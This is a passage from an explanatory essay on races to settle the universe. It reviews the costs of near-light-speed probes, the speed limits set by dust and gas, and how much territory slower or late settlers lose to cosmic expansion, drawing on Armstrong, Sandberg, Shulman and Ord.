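Settlers might also want to leave inhabited systems alone. This would hardly slow them, because a galaxy like the Milky Way has some 250 billion stars and a probe can land near another one. But they would give up territory, and Locusts might take the systems they spare. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that occupy a place only to keep others from using it. Eudaimonians could guard inhabited systems this way, using a few probes and forgoing the resources there.

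Living well along the way delays settlers more if their replicators are heavy. If settlers devote only 1% of a star's output to launching probes and the rest to good lives, sending 30-gram replicators to every galaxy in range would take about ten days instead of a little over two hours. Sending 500-tonne replicators, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper bound, would take 439,000 years instead of 4,390. Diverting energy earlier, while settlers are still building their industry, causes more delay because it slows all later growth, and the delays add up if a journey has thousands of stops.

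Settlers could still need to spend resources on defence after every galaxy has an owner. The critic who worried about mutation also argued that if settlers can't defend a place efficiently, they will have to put everything into weapons to survive. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large. He conceded that the need for defence might spoil very long-term plans, such as using a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, when a colder universe would allow more computation. Settlers under threat could still use their resources quickly, which would save much of the value, but only if they had time to do it before an attack. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives three conditions that could in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage. Without any of them, Eudaimonians who win half the galaxies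 may never be able to stop competing.

The critic also asked whether the probes might suffer, for instance if running out of energy felt like starving. Shulman thought this would hardly change the total, because probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. The critic eventually conceded that their own view had perhaps been too pessimistic.

They disagreed more about who would pay for Eudaimonian probes. The critic saw no personal benefit in funding happiness in distant galaxies, and thought probes that merely reproduce would be easier to build. Shulman answered that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that Locust probes are not an exciting cause. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers defence, scientific information and, within our own galaxy, shipments of material on slow orbits over millions of years.

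This answer works better if launching takes a lot of resources. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that it would take an advanced civilisation so few that small groups could eventually do it alone, and they mention utilitarians, space enthusiasts and religious groups as candidates. Both the Eudaimonians and anyone who wanted to launch Locusts would then need few backers.

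## 2013–2018: What near-light-speed probes cost and what limits their speed

Shulman's settlers can put off their other goals without losing the race only if they have the resources to travel about as fast as anyone else. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated in 2013 what resources that would take. They used exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. Their estimate depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually copy or harness anything that nature already does, including self-replication. The second is that machines can take over any task a person can do, so a very large job needs only enough time and energy.

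The 30-gram replicator is just the part that has to arrive. Most of what the settlers launch is fuel for stopping it.

### Braking

A launcher at home can accelerate a probe, but at first nobody at the destination can slow it down. A braking rocket has to slow its payload and all the fuel that it has not burned yet, so the mass it needs rises very steeply with speed. To stop from speed v, it needs a starting mass of

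m₀ = m₁ × ((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))^(c/2u),

where m₁ is the mass that arrives and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. If the engine turns a fraction η of the fuel's mass into energy, u/c is √(2η − η²). After setting aside 5% of the rocket for engine and structure, Armstrong and Sandberg put η at 17.6% for antimatter, 0.356% for nuclear fusion and 0.0787% for fission. The exhaust speeds are then 57%, 8.4% and 4% of light speed. The table gives the starting mass for a 30-gram replicator.

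| Speed before braking | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% of c | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% of c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 1.5 times the mass of Jupiter |

For each engine, they chose the highest of these speeds it could reach with a manageable mass, and rounded the masses up. The results were a 35-tonne fission probe at 50% of light speed, a 15-tonne fusion probe at 80% and a 5-kilogram antimatter probe at 99%.

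The probe's mass depends heavily on the engine's efficiency. The fission design assumes that the rocket extracts 90% of the energy in its uranium, which the paper describes as probably its least conservative assumption. At 50%, which the paper says current reactor designs could exceed, the same probe would weigh about 3,500 tonnes.

However, the table ignores how cosmic expansion slows a coasting probe. After 11 billion years, a probe launched at 99% of light speed needs a starting mass of only 1 kilogram to stop, instead of 3.2 kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 1-kilogram probe with no braking rocket, meant for galaxies so distant that expansion alone slows it enough. Very few galaxies in range are that distant. By the exact law for coasting probes, one launched at 99% of light speed is still moving at more than 57% of light speed when it reaches nearly 90% of the galaxies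 in its range.

A magnetic sail could brake against the gas or magnetic field of the target galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out to stay conservative. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) describes such sails as usable only on craft that are already massive, such as nuclear rockets.

A gun may be a better way around the rocket equation. In his 2018 talk *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong credits the idea to the engineer Eric Drexler and says it took him a long time to convince himself it worked. The probe fires its payload backwards on arrival, so the payload stops while the gun and any leftover fuel fly on, and nothing has to slow the fuel down. If the gun wasted no energy, stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed would take less than 6 kilograms of fusion fuel, compared with 13.6 tonnes for the rocket. From 99%, it would take about 50 kilograms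 instead of 1.3 billion tonnes.

A payload decelerating at a million times Earth's gravity would need an actual gun barrel 56 million kilometres long to lose that much speed, almost the distance from Mercury to the Sun. Armstrong thinks it more realistic for the payload to unfold a sail and for a laser on the probe to push it. If this works, fast probes do not depend on antimatter, and the launch budgets that follow are far too high for fusion.

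### Power from Mercury

To launch the probes, Armstrong and Sandberg propose surrounding the Sun with a Dyson swarm, many separate orbiting mirrors that concentrate sunlight onto engines or solar cells. The material would come from Mercury. If half the planet's mass is usable, it would provide 3.9 kilograms for each square metre of a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. They think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by struts, would be enough.

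The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels capture a third of the light that falls on them, a tenth of that energy goes into launching rock into space, and turning the rock into working collectors takes five years. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about nine megajoules. On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors supplies enough energy in five years to lift the material for roughly 670 more square kilometres, and six rounds would surround the Sun. In the full calculation, the work takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is removed in the last four years.

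The individual numbers matter much less than whether the collectors can power the mining, processing and construction of more collectors without outside help. If they can, growth is exponential and a less efficient process only adds a few rounds of construction. If each round needs people or scarce parts from elsewhere, construction could take almost any length of time. Construction also matters more to a race than the launch does, because it takes three decades and the launch takes hours. A delay of just ten years would make Shulman's Eudaimonians lose practically everything to a neighbour ten light-years away.

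### The bill for every galaxy

A probe coasts for most of its trip, so reaching a distant galaxy takes hardly more energy than reaching a near one. This makes it feasible to send probes directly to every galaxy in range. Fixed launchers push the probes with magnetic coils, lasers or particle beams, and lose half the energy. Lasers and particle beams don't need a barrel, as magnetic coils do.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No braking rocket |
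|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed | 50% of c | 80% of c | 99% of c | 99% of c |
| Mass of one probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Number of probes | 231 million | 1.52 billion | 165 billion | 165 billion |
| Energy per probe, in joules | 4.87 × 10²⁰ | 8.99 × 10²⁰ | 3.19 × 10¹⁸ | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sunlight needed, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Sunlight needed, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

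The paper gives the kinetic energy of the 1-kilogram probe as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is ten times too high. The correct figure is 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules, a fifth of the 5-kilogram probe's energy at the same speed. Only this figure is consistent with the paper's total of 9.05 × 10²⁸ joules for the fleet.

The six hours in the paper's title refers to the fusion fleet. That fleet needs more energy than the antimatter fleet, although it is slower and has fewer than a hundredth as many probes, because each fusion probe weighs 3,000 times as much as an antimatter probe. Nearly all of that weight is braking fuel. The antimatter figure includes the energy stored in the antimatter but not the energy lost in making it, which could be large.

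The bottom row scales everything up in proportion to the replicator's mass, without accounting for the limited supply of uranium for fission. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that their calculation uses, so even the fleet of 30-gram replicators would need roughly a third of the planet's stock. A fleet of 500-tonne replicators would need about six million times as much uranium as Mercury contains. The other fleets do not have this problem, because the giant planets have plenty of hydrogen for fusion and settlers can make antimatter from energy.

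Even 11,400 years is short compared with a journey of billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg say settlers could further cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand by aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there. A lone civilisation that can build the machines can clearly spare the energy for the trip. If there are rivals, the question is how much faster a civilisation could travel by using more energy.

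### The price of another nine

Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed, or from 99.9% to 99.99%, cuts the remaining gap to light speed by a factor of ten and multiplies γ by about 3.2. A probe that must stop at its destination also needs more fuel, and with the antimatter rocket its launch mass grows by a factor of 7.6. Together, these two increases multiply the energy per probe by 24. Sandberg's 2018 paper uses an ideal rocket that turns all its fuel into light, for which the factor would be ten.

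These factors are small compared with what dust can do. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine an unshielded probe that can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about as much as a grenade releases, and repair any lesser damage. At 99% of light speed, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits that hard. It would be about ten microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). For one probe to arrive on average, settlers must launch

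R = e^(dAρ)

of them, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. With a cross-section of one square centimetre and the farthest galaxies in range, R is 30.7. The paper rounds this up to 40. (It also gives the distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, a misprint for gigaparsecs, or 13.3 billion light-years.)

At higher speeds, smaller grains become dangerous, and small grains are much more common. In the paper's dust model, the number of grains wider than a falls as a^(−2.5), so the number of dangerous ones grows as (γ − 1)^(5/6). Armstrong and Sandberg stop at 99% of the speed of light. The fourth column below extends their law to higher speeds over the same distance.

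| Launch speed | Launch mass with antimatter braking | Energy per probe, relative to 99% | Probes per galaxy if dust stays as dense as today | Probes per galaxy if expansion thins the dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of c | 3.2 kg | 1 | 31 | 3 |
| 99.9% of c | 24 kg | 24 | 17,000 | 15 |
| 99.99% of c | 186 kg | 580 | 200 billion | 1,800 |

If the figures in the fourth column are right, unshielded probes face a nearly absolute speed limit. A fleet at 99.9% of light speed would need about three years of the Sun's output instead of 2.3 hours, which a patient civilisation could still collect. At 99.99%, it would need more than 800 million years of output.

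But the formula keeps dust density at today's value for the whole journey. Dust between galaxies should thin out as the universe expands, unless galaxies keep supplying more. A coasting probe also slows down relative to the dust, so fewer grains remain dangerous. The last column includes both effects, using the same cosmological constants as the paper. Launching the fleet at 99.99% of light speed would then take the energy of about seven years of sunlight, and the practical speed limit, written as a percentage of light speed, would gain more than one extra nine.

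The amount of dangerous dust is even less certain. Armstrong and Sandberg took their density from an observational upper limit and spread it over grains of up to a centimetre, though they note that most dust models stop near one micron. If intergalactic space contained no grains larger than a micron, no single grain could destroy their probe until γ reached about 6,800. They also warn that ten times as many large grains would make it hard to reach anything beyond the Local Group. By their own formula, however, 40 probes per galaxy would still be enough out to a tenth of the distance, or 1.3 billion light-years.

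Large dust grains are hard to count even near the Sun. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated that a grain of about 15 microns would destroy a one-gram craft traveling at 20% of light speed to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Using a standard model of grain sizes, they put the chance of hitting one on the way at 10⁻⁵⁰. But spacecraft and radar have detected larger grains entering the solar system than the model allows. From those measurements, they estimated an 8 in 100 million chance of hitting a grain above 10 microns. The two estimates differ by more than forty orders of magnitude. Both are negligible for a trip to Alpha Centauri, but the difference could matter for a probe to another galaxy, which could travel billions of times farther.

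Long trips are more dangerous than short ones even in the same dust, because a probe that meets more grains should expect the largest of them to be larger. Sandberg calculates that a probe crossing the whole plane of the Milky Way should be ready for a grain between 7,000 and 20 million times as wide as the typical grain it meets in the first 150 million kilometres. Comets and asteroids hardly add to the danger, because they are so rare that a probe could cross the galaxy many times without hitting one.

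### Gas, heat and radiation

The thin gas between the stars hits a fast probe as a beam of particles from straight ahead. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022), in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*, describe how protons and electrons produce X-rays and gamma rays as they stop inside a shield, which makes the shield a source of radiation. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) finds that unprotected electronics would degrade within minutes. It proposes stripping the electrons from incoming atoms before deflecting the charged nuclei with a magnetic field.

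At 20% of light speed, ordinary materials are enough to protect a probe. Hoang and colleagues find that gas atoms penetrate only a few millimetres, and that one to three millimetres of graphite would keep dust from melting the craft on a trip to Alpha Centauri. At 99%, each proton carries about 300 times as much energy and penetrates much deeper. Erosion also increases with distance. Hoang and colleagues estimate that dust removes half a millimetre of surface by the time the craft has swept up 3 × 10¹⁷ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre. At the gas density that Sandberg uses, a thousand light-years of travel inside the galaxy would wear away almost a metre, even at 20% of light speed.

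*The Physics of Interstellar Travel* predicts that interstellar craft will be long and thin, a shape that can lose some length to erosion. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) gives a more optimistic assessment of erosion, concluding that a light sail could in principle cross thousands of light-years without major damage if it folds up after launch.

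The gas also heats whatever it hits. Sandberg gives the incoming power per square metre as

I = γ(γ − 1)ρc²v,

where ρ is now the density of the gas. At γ = 3, or 94% of light speed, this comes to 150 kilowatts. The probe warms up until it radiates heat as fast as it absorbs it, so a shape with a small front and long sides stays cooler. A cube one metre wide reaches 1,800 kelvin, roughly the melting point of iron, at γ = 12.2. A rod of the same length with a front of one square centimetre gets there only at γ = 96.

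Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, is more pessimistic. The paper concludes that gas would barely slow a fast probe, because the probe's resistance to being slowed grows as γ³ while the drag grows only as γ², but that heat would destroy any unprotected front surface. The claim about heat is too strong, because heat rules out some materials and shapes at these speeds but not passive shields in general. Gangwar calculates a heat load of 116 kilowatts per square metre at 99% of light speed, but according to the paper's own formula, that is the load at 90%, and the load at 99% would be nearly 13 times higher. A dark surface could radiate away the lower load at about 1,200 kelvin and the higher one at about 2,250 kelvin. The higher temperature is too hot for iron but well below the 4,000 kelvin at which Hoang and colleagues have graphite melting.

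Gas is mostly a problem inside galaxies. The universe contains on average about one proton per four cubic metres, while Sandberg's figure for interstellar gas is 600,000 per cubic metre. A probe travelling 10 billion light-years between galaxies therefore meets about as much gas as one travelling 4,000 light-years within a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg recognise that gas may make direct launches from the Sun impossible, and suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. A probe that covers the first 10,000 light-years at half the speed of light falls 10,000 years behind light. Over 10 billion light-years, that delay lowers its average speed by one part in a million.

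Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, looked for a speed limit that no engineer could get around. They consider travel inside a galaxy safe only below γ = 1.3 (64% of light speed), the speed at which collisions between protons start to produce pions. Above γ = 9.1, the collisions also produce antiprotons. They assume that advanced technology can deal with such collisions, but concede that this may be wrong.

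Even in otherwise empty space, a probe would hit the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. At a γ of about 100 million, its photons hit the probe as gamma rays energetic enough to create electrons and positrons in the hull. The drag becomes severe at about the same speed. A probe at that limit would arrive some ten seconds after light on a trip of 10 billion light-years. The radiation hardly affects slower probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that it would slow theirs by less than one part in ten billion over a billion years.

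### How far shielding raises the ceiling

Between 99% of light speed and the limit set by the microwave background, the ceiling depends on how settlers build their probes. Energy alone does not set one. If settlers can turn matter entirely into energy, and they make a fraction f of their resources into probes and use the rest to launch them, Sandberg's formula gives

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

Turning a tenth of the resources into probes lets them reach 99.5% of light speed, and turning only a hundredth into probes lets them reach 99.995%. The need to brake and collisions with dust limit most designs to lower speeds.

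Sandberg derives a dust limit by assuming that a probe survives any impact too weak to break all of its chemical bonds. This gives

γ = 1 + km/(m_d c²),

where m is the mass of the probe, m_d is the mass of the grain and k is the energy needed to break up a kilogram of the probe, 66 megajoules for diamond. As a plausible hazard he takes a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, about a tenth of a millimetre wide. The table puts this limit for three probes alongside the others. The last column ignores the expansion of the universe.

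| What sets the limit | Gamma | Speed | Delay behind light over 10 billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with gas begin to produce pions | 1.3 | 64% of c | 5.6 billion years |
| Dust, for a 5 kg probe | 2.5 | 91% of c | 940 million years |
| Heat in a galaxy, for a one-metre iron cube | 12.2 | 99.7% of c | 34 million years |
| Dust, for a 50 kg probe | 15.7 | 99.8% of c | 20 million years |
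| Heat in a galaxy, for a thin iron rod | 96 | 99.995% of c | 540,000 years |
| Dust, for a 500 kg probe | 148 | 99.998% of c | 230,000 years |
| Microwave background | 100 million | all but a few parts in 10¹⁷ | about ten seconds |

The dust figures are optimistic because they assume that an impact spreads its energy evenly through the probe, whereas a real one would drill a cone through part of it. With a tenth of the toughness, each probe would need ten times the mass to reach the same speed. More shielding does still let a probe travel faster. If the extra mass makes the probe longer without enlarging its front, doubling the mass roughly doubles the γ it can survive.

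A probe with a front of only one square centimetre would have to be very long. Armstrong and Sandberg's 5-kilogram probe would be about 23 metres long at the density of graphite, and their 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 kilometres long at the density of water. A probe that keeps its proportions as it grows has a bigger front and gets hit more often, which cancels most of the benefit of being tougher. Under the paper's dust law, such a probe needs 32 times the mass to double γ at the same rate of loss, and over 300 times the mass to go from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light.

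Settlers can also keep grains from hitting the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light shield that flies ahead and ionises incoming particles so that a magnetic field on the probe can push them aside, and Hoang and colleagues describe a similar foil. Neither team calculated how well this would work at 99% of light speed. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* describes the largest grains as impossible to shield against. The remaining options are to send more probes and to make them thinner. Making them thinner helps more, because halving a probe's frontal area reduces the number of probes needed to its square root. At 99.9% of light speed, that would reduce the 17,000 probes per galaxy in the fourth column to about 130.

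Settlers therefore don't all share one speed limit, but mature settlers who cross the same space with the same technology have the same options, whatever they value. A settler willing to use far more resources gains little speed. If dust stays as dense as it is today, launching 1,000 times as many of Armstrong and Sandberg's unshielded probes would raise their top speed from 99% to about 99.91% of the speed of light, and another factor of 1,000 would raise it to 99.97%. The second increase would get the probes to a galaxy 10 billion light-years away about six million years earlier.

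Better engineering could make a larger difference. A group that can build a shield for 99.9% of light speed would reach the same galaxy 91 million years before one limited to 99%. That advantage lasts only until the other group learns to build the same shield, though this would not help the probes it has already launched.

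## How much territory a slower settler loses when it has no rivals

A settler with no rivals can reach a galaxy 91 million years late and still find it empty. It loses only the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of range before it arrives. How many it loses depends on its speed, when it leaves and, more than one might expect, whether its probes coast the whole way or stop to relaunch.

### The cube law

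A restarting settler that averages a fraction F of light speed can reach F³ of the territory light could reach. That is 12.5% at half the speed of light, 51% at 80% and 97% at 99%. Ord gives the example of 10% of light speed, at which the settler could reach a thousandth of the matter, still about 20 million galaxies by his count.

The number of galaxies a settler can reach without rivals is proportional to the cube of its speed. About half of a sphere's volume lies in the outermost fifth of its radius, so a settler that is a fifth slower than light loses about half the galaxies it could have reached at light speed. If its speed falls short of light speed by a small fraction δ, it loses a fraction close to 3δ.

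A restarting settler reaches any given fraction of the galaxies in its smaller sphere in the same time that light takes to reach that fraction in the larger one. Ord points out that the settler, like light, would reach half of its galaxies within 30 billion years.

The law assumes that galaxies are spread evenly, which is roughly true only over distances of 300 million light-years or more. A restarting settler needs about 2% of light speed to get that far. At lower speeds, its territory depends on which galaxies happen to be nearby, and below about 0.2% of light speed it may never leave the Milky Way.

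### One launch and no stops

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes can travel if they are launched once and then coast. The table combines their distances and galaxy counts with Sandberg's figure of 4.71 billion parsecs for light. The last two columns are arithmetic: the cube of the ratio of the coasting distance to light's distance, and the cube of the speed.

| Launch speed | Coasting reach, in billions of parsecs | Galaxies in range when coasting | Share of light's volume, coasting | Share of light's volume, restarting |
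|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 1.24 | 116 million | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| 80% of c | 2.33 | 762 million | 12% | 51% |
| 99% of c | 4.09 | 4.13 billion | 65% | 97% |

By the same count, light would reach about 6.3 billion galaxies. Ord's figure of 20 billion is higher mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. The shares do not depend on which count is right.

A coasting probe launched at 99% of light speed thus gives up about 35% of the volume, although light is only 1% faster. The reason is that the probe does not stay at 99%. Let

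p = γv/c

be its momentum at launch, in units of its mass times the speed of light. By the exact law for coasting probes, the probe moves at a fraction p/√(a² + p²) of light speed once the universe has grown by a factor a. In a short time dt it covers v·dt/a of comoving distance, and since the universe grows at the rate H, dt equals da/(aH). Adding up all the steps from today onwards gives the coasting reach:

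∫ p/√(a² + p²) × c da/(a²H), from a = 1 to infinity.

For light, the fraction in front is always 1. With the constants Armstrong and Sandberg used, the integral reproduces all three distances in the table.

The fraction stays near 1 while a is much smaller than p, and drops once a passes p. For a launch at 99% of light speed, p is 7.0, so the probe will have slowed to 71% of light speed when the universe is seven times its present size, about 33 billion years from now. Light leaving then could still cross about 17.3/7, or 2.5, billion light-years, measured at today's scale, and the probe misses much of that distance. A probe with ten times the momentum doesn't slow to 71% until the universe is ten times larger still, when light has only a tenth as far left to go. For launches near light speed, the lost distance therefore falls as 1/γ.

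A simple formula comes close to the full integral. If the universe already expanded exponentially, a coasting probe would reach a fraction

(v/c) × γ/(γ + 1)

of the distance that light reaches. This gives 27%, 50% and 87% for the three speeds, within about two percent of the ratios in the table. For slow probes γ is close to 1 and the second factor is one half, which matches Ord's remark that coasting costs up to 50% of the distance. For fast probes, the second factor falls short of 1 by about 1/γ.

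A restarting settler's shortfall is only about 1/(2γ²), so each extra nine in its speed helps it much more. The next table comes from evaluating the integral at higher speeds with the same constants.

| Launch speed | Gamma | Volume lost when coasting | Volume lost when restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of c | 7.1 | 35% | 3% |
| 99.9% of c | 22.4 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 99.99% of c | 70.7 | 4% | 0.03% |
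| 99.999% of c | 224 | 1.4% | 0.003% |

The rule that a settler travelling 1% slower loses 3% of the galaxies holds only if the settler keeps its speed up. For a settler that coasts, raising the launch speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed, an increase of less than 1%, adds about a third to the number of galaxies it reaches. Using more energy to launch faster therefore gains a lone coasting settler substantial territory, even though its probes reach the nearer galaxies only slightly sooner.

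### What a few stops recover

Settlers can get most of this territory without faster probes. In Armstrong's calculations for Sandberg's paper, a probe at half the speed of light reaches 1.24 billion parsecs on one launch. Stopping to relaunch every billion years extends this to 2.31 billion parsecs, and relaunching continually extends it to 2.36 billion. At 80% of light speed, these stops add 60% to the distance, and continual relaunching adds 61%.

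Stopping once every billion years is enough to keep a probe near its top speed, because the universe expands slowly. At half the speed of light, a coasting probe loses about 5% of its speed in a billion years, so its average speed is only two or three percent below its top speed. At 99% of light speed, it loses about 0.14% over the same period.

By the simple formula above, relaunching multiplies the reach by 1 + 1/γ, a gain of 87% at half the speed of light but only 14% at 99%. The 87% is close to the 90% from the full integration. Sandberg writes that relaunching adds the most volume at speeds near 80% of light speed. Under the exact law for coasting probes, it adds the most distance near that speed but the most volume at about 92%, where the added volume is roughly half of the total that light could reach.

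Even one stop greatly increases the territory that a settler travelling near light speed can reach. Suppose a probe launched at 99% of light speed stops when it has slowed to about 87%, then relaunches at 99%. The stop would come around 23 billion years from now, when the universe is four times its present size. It would raise the settler's share of the volume that light could reach from 65% to about 82%. Two well-timed stops would raise it to almost 90%.

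The stops cost little if they are short compared with the flights. If a settler flies at speed v, covers a distance d between stops and spends a time t at each one, its average speed is

v / (1 + vt/d).

Sandberg prints this as v plus t/d, which cannot be right, because longer stops would then make the settler faster. He suggests waypoints about 100 million parsecs apart, the typical size of the large voids between galaxies, and assumes it takes about 40 years to put a new site's resources to use. Those stops would slow the settler by about one part in eight million. They would also use few resources, because a waypoint on a given route needs to launch only one probe, or enough probes to make up for expected losses on the next leg.

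However, each stop adds another chance of failure. A coasting probe has to build its industry only once, at its target, whereas a probe with two stops has to do so three times in a row. If each landing had a 90% chance of success, two stops would reduce the chance of settling any particular distant galaxy from 90% to 73%, which would cancel much of the gain. Sending several probes to each waypoint would protect against accidents but not against a design flaw they all share.

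### The cost of leaving late

Each year of waiting takes about one light-year off a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. The volume therefore shrinks by 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in five billion. A settler travelling at half the speed of light has a radius half as large, which shrinks half as fast. The proportional loss is therefore much the same at any speed from 2% of light speed upwards.

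The table below compares delay with speed. The middle column follows from Ord's constants, and the last column shows how much slower a restarting settler would have to be to lose the same share. Ord's own table rounds the last three losses to 2%, 20% and 80%.

| Delay before launch | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Speed shortfall with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 1 part in 16.5 billion |
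| 11,400 years | 2 millionths | 0.7 millionths |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.006% |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion years | 17% | 6% |
| 10 billion years | 83% | 45% |

The longest launch time that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate is 11,400 years, for a fusion fleet carrying 500-tonne replicators. In that time about 35,000 galaxies move out of reach, only two millionths of the total. If the probes leave at an even rate throughout the launch period, the average delay is half as long and the loss is about one millionth.

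A lone settler should therefore accept long delays for small gains in speed. Ord says a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved speed by one part in five billion. Because volume grows with the cube of speed, a third of that improvement would be enough. A restarting settler would break even by waiting about 165 million years for probes 1% faster. A coasting settler could wait more than 1.5 billion years for an increase from 99% to 99.9% of light speed and still reach as many galaxies.

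The settler can send a fleet early and still send a faster one later. Suppose it sends one fleet now at 99% of light speed, and another a million years later at 99.9%. Ignoring expansion, the later fleet overtakes the earlier one after about 110 million light-years, so it is the first to reach all but a few thousand nearby galaxies. The early fleet uses some of the settler's energy, but it also gives the settler more sites for research and for building launchers.

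Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that losing whole galaxies every year does not call for a rush to develop intergalactic travel, because what matters is the share of humanity's potential that is lost, and that share is tiny. Someone who sees the loss of three galaxies a year as enormous, however many others remain, should value small improvements elsewhere just as highly. If 20 billion galaxies are at stake, raising the chance of success by one part in five billion is worth four galaxies on average.

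If a civilisation's yearly chance of destroying itself is above one in 5.5 billion, its expected loss from that risk is larger than its loss from a year of cosmic expansion. Even at a yearly risk of one in a million, the expected loss would be thousands of times the loss from expansion. Whether a lone civilisation should hurry therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is safer before it launches or after. An early fleet could serve as insurance against self-destruction at home while the people there make up their minds.

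Settlers who arrive late also lose the starlight that escaped before they came, which a count of galaxies leaves out. Ord estimates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their lifetimes. Dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. For settlers who can use methods like this, the lost starlight is a small part of the energy available from a galaxy. Settlers who depend on starlight lose more by being late, though many of the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years.

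### Which values cost a lone settler territory

A settler with no rivals loses little territory if its values only delay the launch. A million years of deliberation loses it 0.02% of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. Sending heavy antimatter probes while using 99% of the Sun's output for good lives would take 439,000 years, a loss of 0.008%. Launching 1,000-tonne crewed ships to every galaxy would take 8,800 years, a loss of less than two millionths.

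Settlers would lose territory by sending crewed ships first if the passengers could not travel as fast as a small replicator. At 50% of light speed, with stops to relaunch, crewed ships would reach 12.5% of the volume light could reach, compared with 97% for replicators at 99%. At 99% of light speed, dust would destroy nearly all unshielded probes sent to the edge of their range, whereas at 80% Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that fewer than two launches would be needed for each arrival. A civilisation might accept the greater risk for machines but choose the slower speed for people. If it insisted on having people in the first wave and sent them at 80%, it would give up almost half the volume it could have reached. Sending the machines first would avoid this loss.

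How much territory settlers lose by stopping to live well along the way depends on how often they stop. If they spend a million years at each waypoint, and the waypoints are 100 million parsecs (about 326 million light-years) apart, they travel about 0.3% slower and lose 0.9% of the galaxies they could have reached. If the waypoints are only a million light-years apart, the same stops halve their average speed, and they lose seven eighths of their territory. Even then, they could avoid the loss by sending a probe onwards soon after each landing, while the people who stay behind take as long as they like.

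Some values limit what settlers do with the galaxies they reach. Ord suggests that a civilisation that finds the universe full of simple life might turn from settlement to exploration and stewardship. Settlers who left every inhabited galaxy alone would lose exactly the share of galaxies that have life. If one galaxy in a hundred had life, they would lose as much as they would by waiting about 50 million years. If nearly every galaxy had life, they would lose nearly all of them, however fast they could travel.

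## 2018: Races between groups that start from the same place

In 2018, Sandberg studied races in which two groups of one species set out from the same place at the same time, each trying to claim as much of the universe as it can. A lone settler that deliberates for a million years loses almost none of what it could claim, but a settler with a rival in the same solar system could lose nearly all of it.

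### More resources, every galaxy

If each group knows what the other is planning, the richer one wins everything. Suppose a group has resources of total mass M, makes N probes of mass m out of them, and turns the rest into launch energy. By Sandberg's formula γ = 1/f, its probes reach

γ = M/(Nm).

A group with 1% more resources can send the same number of probes to the same galaxies and give each one a γ that is 1% higher. If the poorer group's probes have a γ of 10, the richer group's probes travel about 0.01% faster and arrive a million years earlier over a distance of 10 billion light-years. The richer group also arrives first at every other galaxy, so it gets all the territory.

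The poorer group could send fewer but faster probes. With half its rival's resources, it can match the rival's speed to half the targets, or exceed that speed to slightly fewer than half. But if the rival finds out which targets these are, it can shift resources there and still win, though it may have to leave some other targets for later. The poorer group therefore needs secrecy, and Sandberg concludes that hidden information and randomised strategies will matter.

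He doesn't calculate how much secrecy would help, but the race closely resembles the Colonel Blotto game from game theory. Two commanders secretly divide their troops among many battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. A commander with half as many troops does best to abandon a random half of the battlefields and fight for the rest on equal terms, winning a quarter of the total on average. If we ignore the minimum resources a probe needs, a group with half the resources could likewise expect a quarter of the galaxies instead of none. But it would have to hide its launches from people in the same solar system, and those launches may use a good part of a star's output.

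The richer group might also prevent the race. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* treats economic power on Earth mainly as a way to get ahead in space or to keep others from competing there.

### Gathering resources on the way

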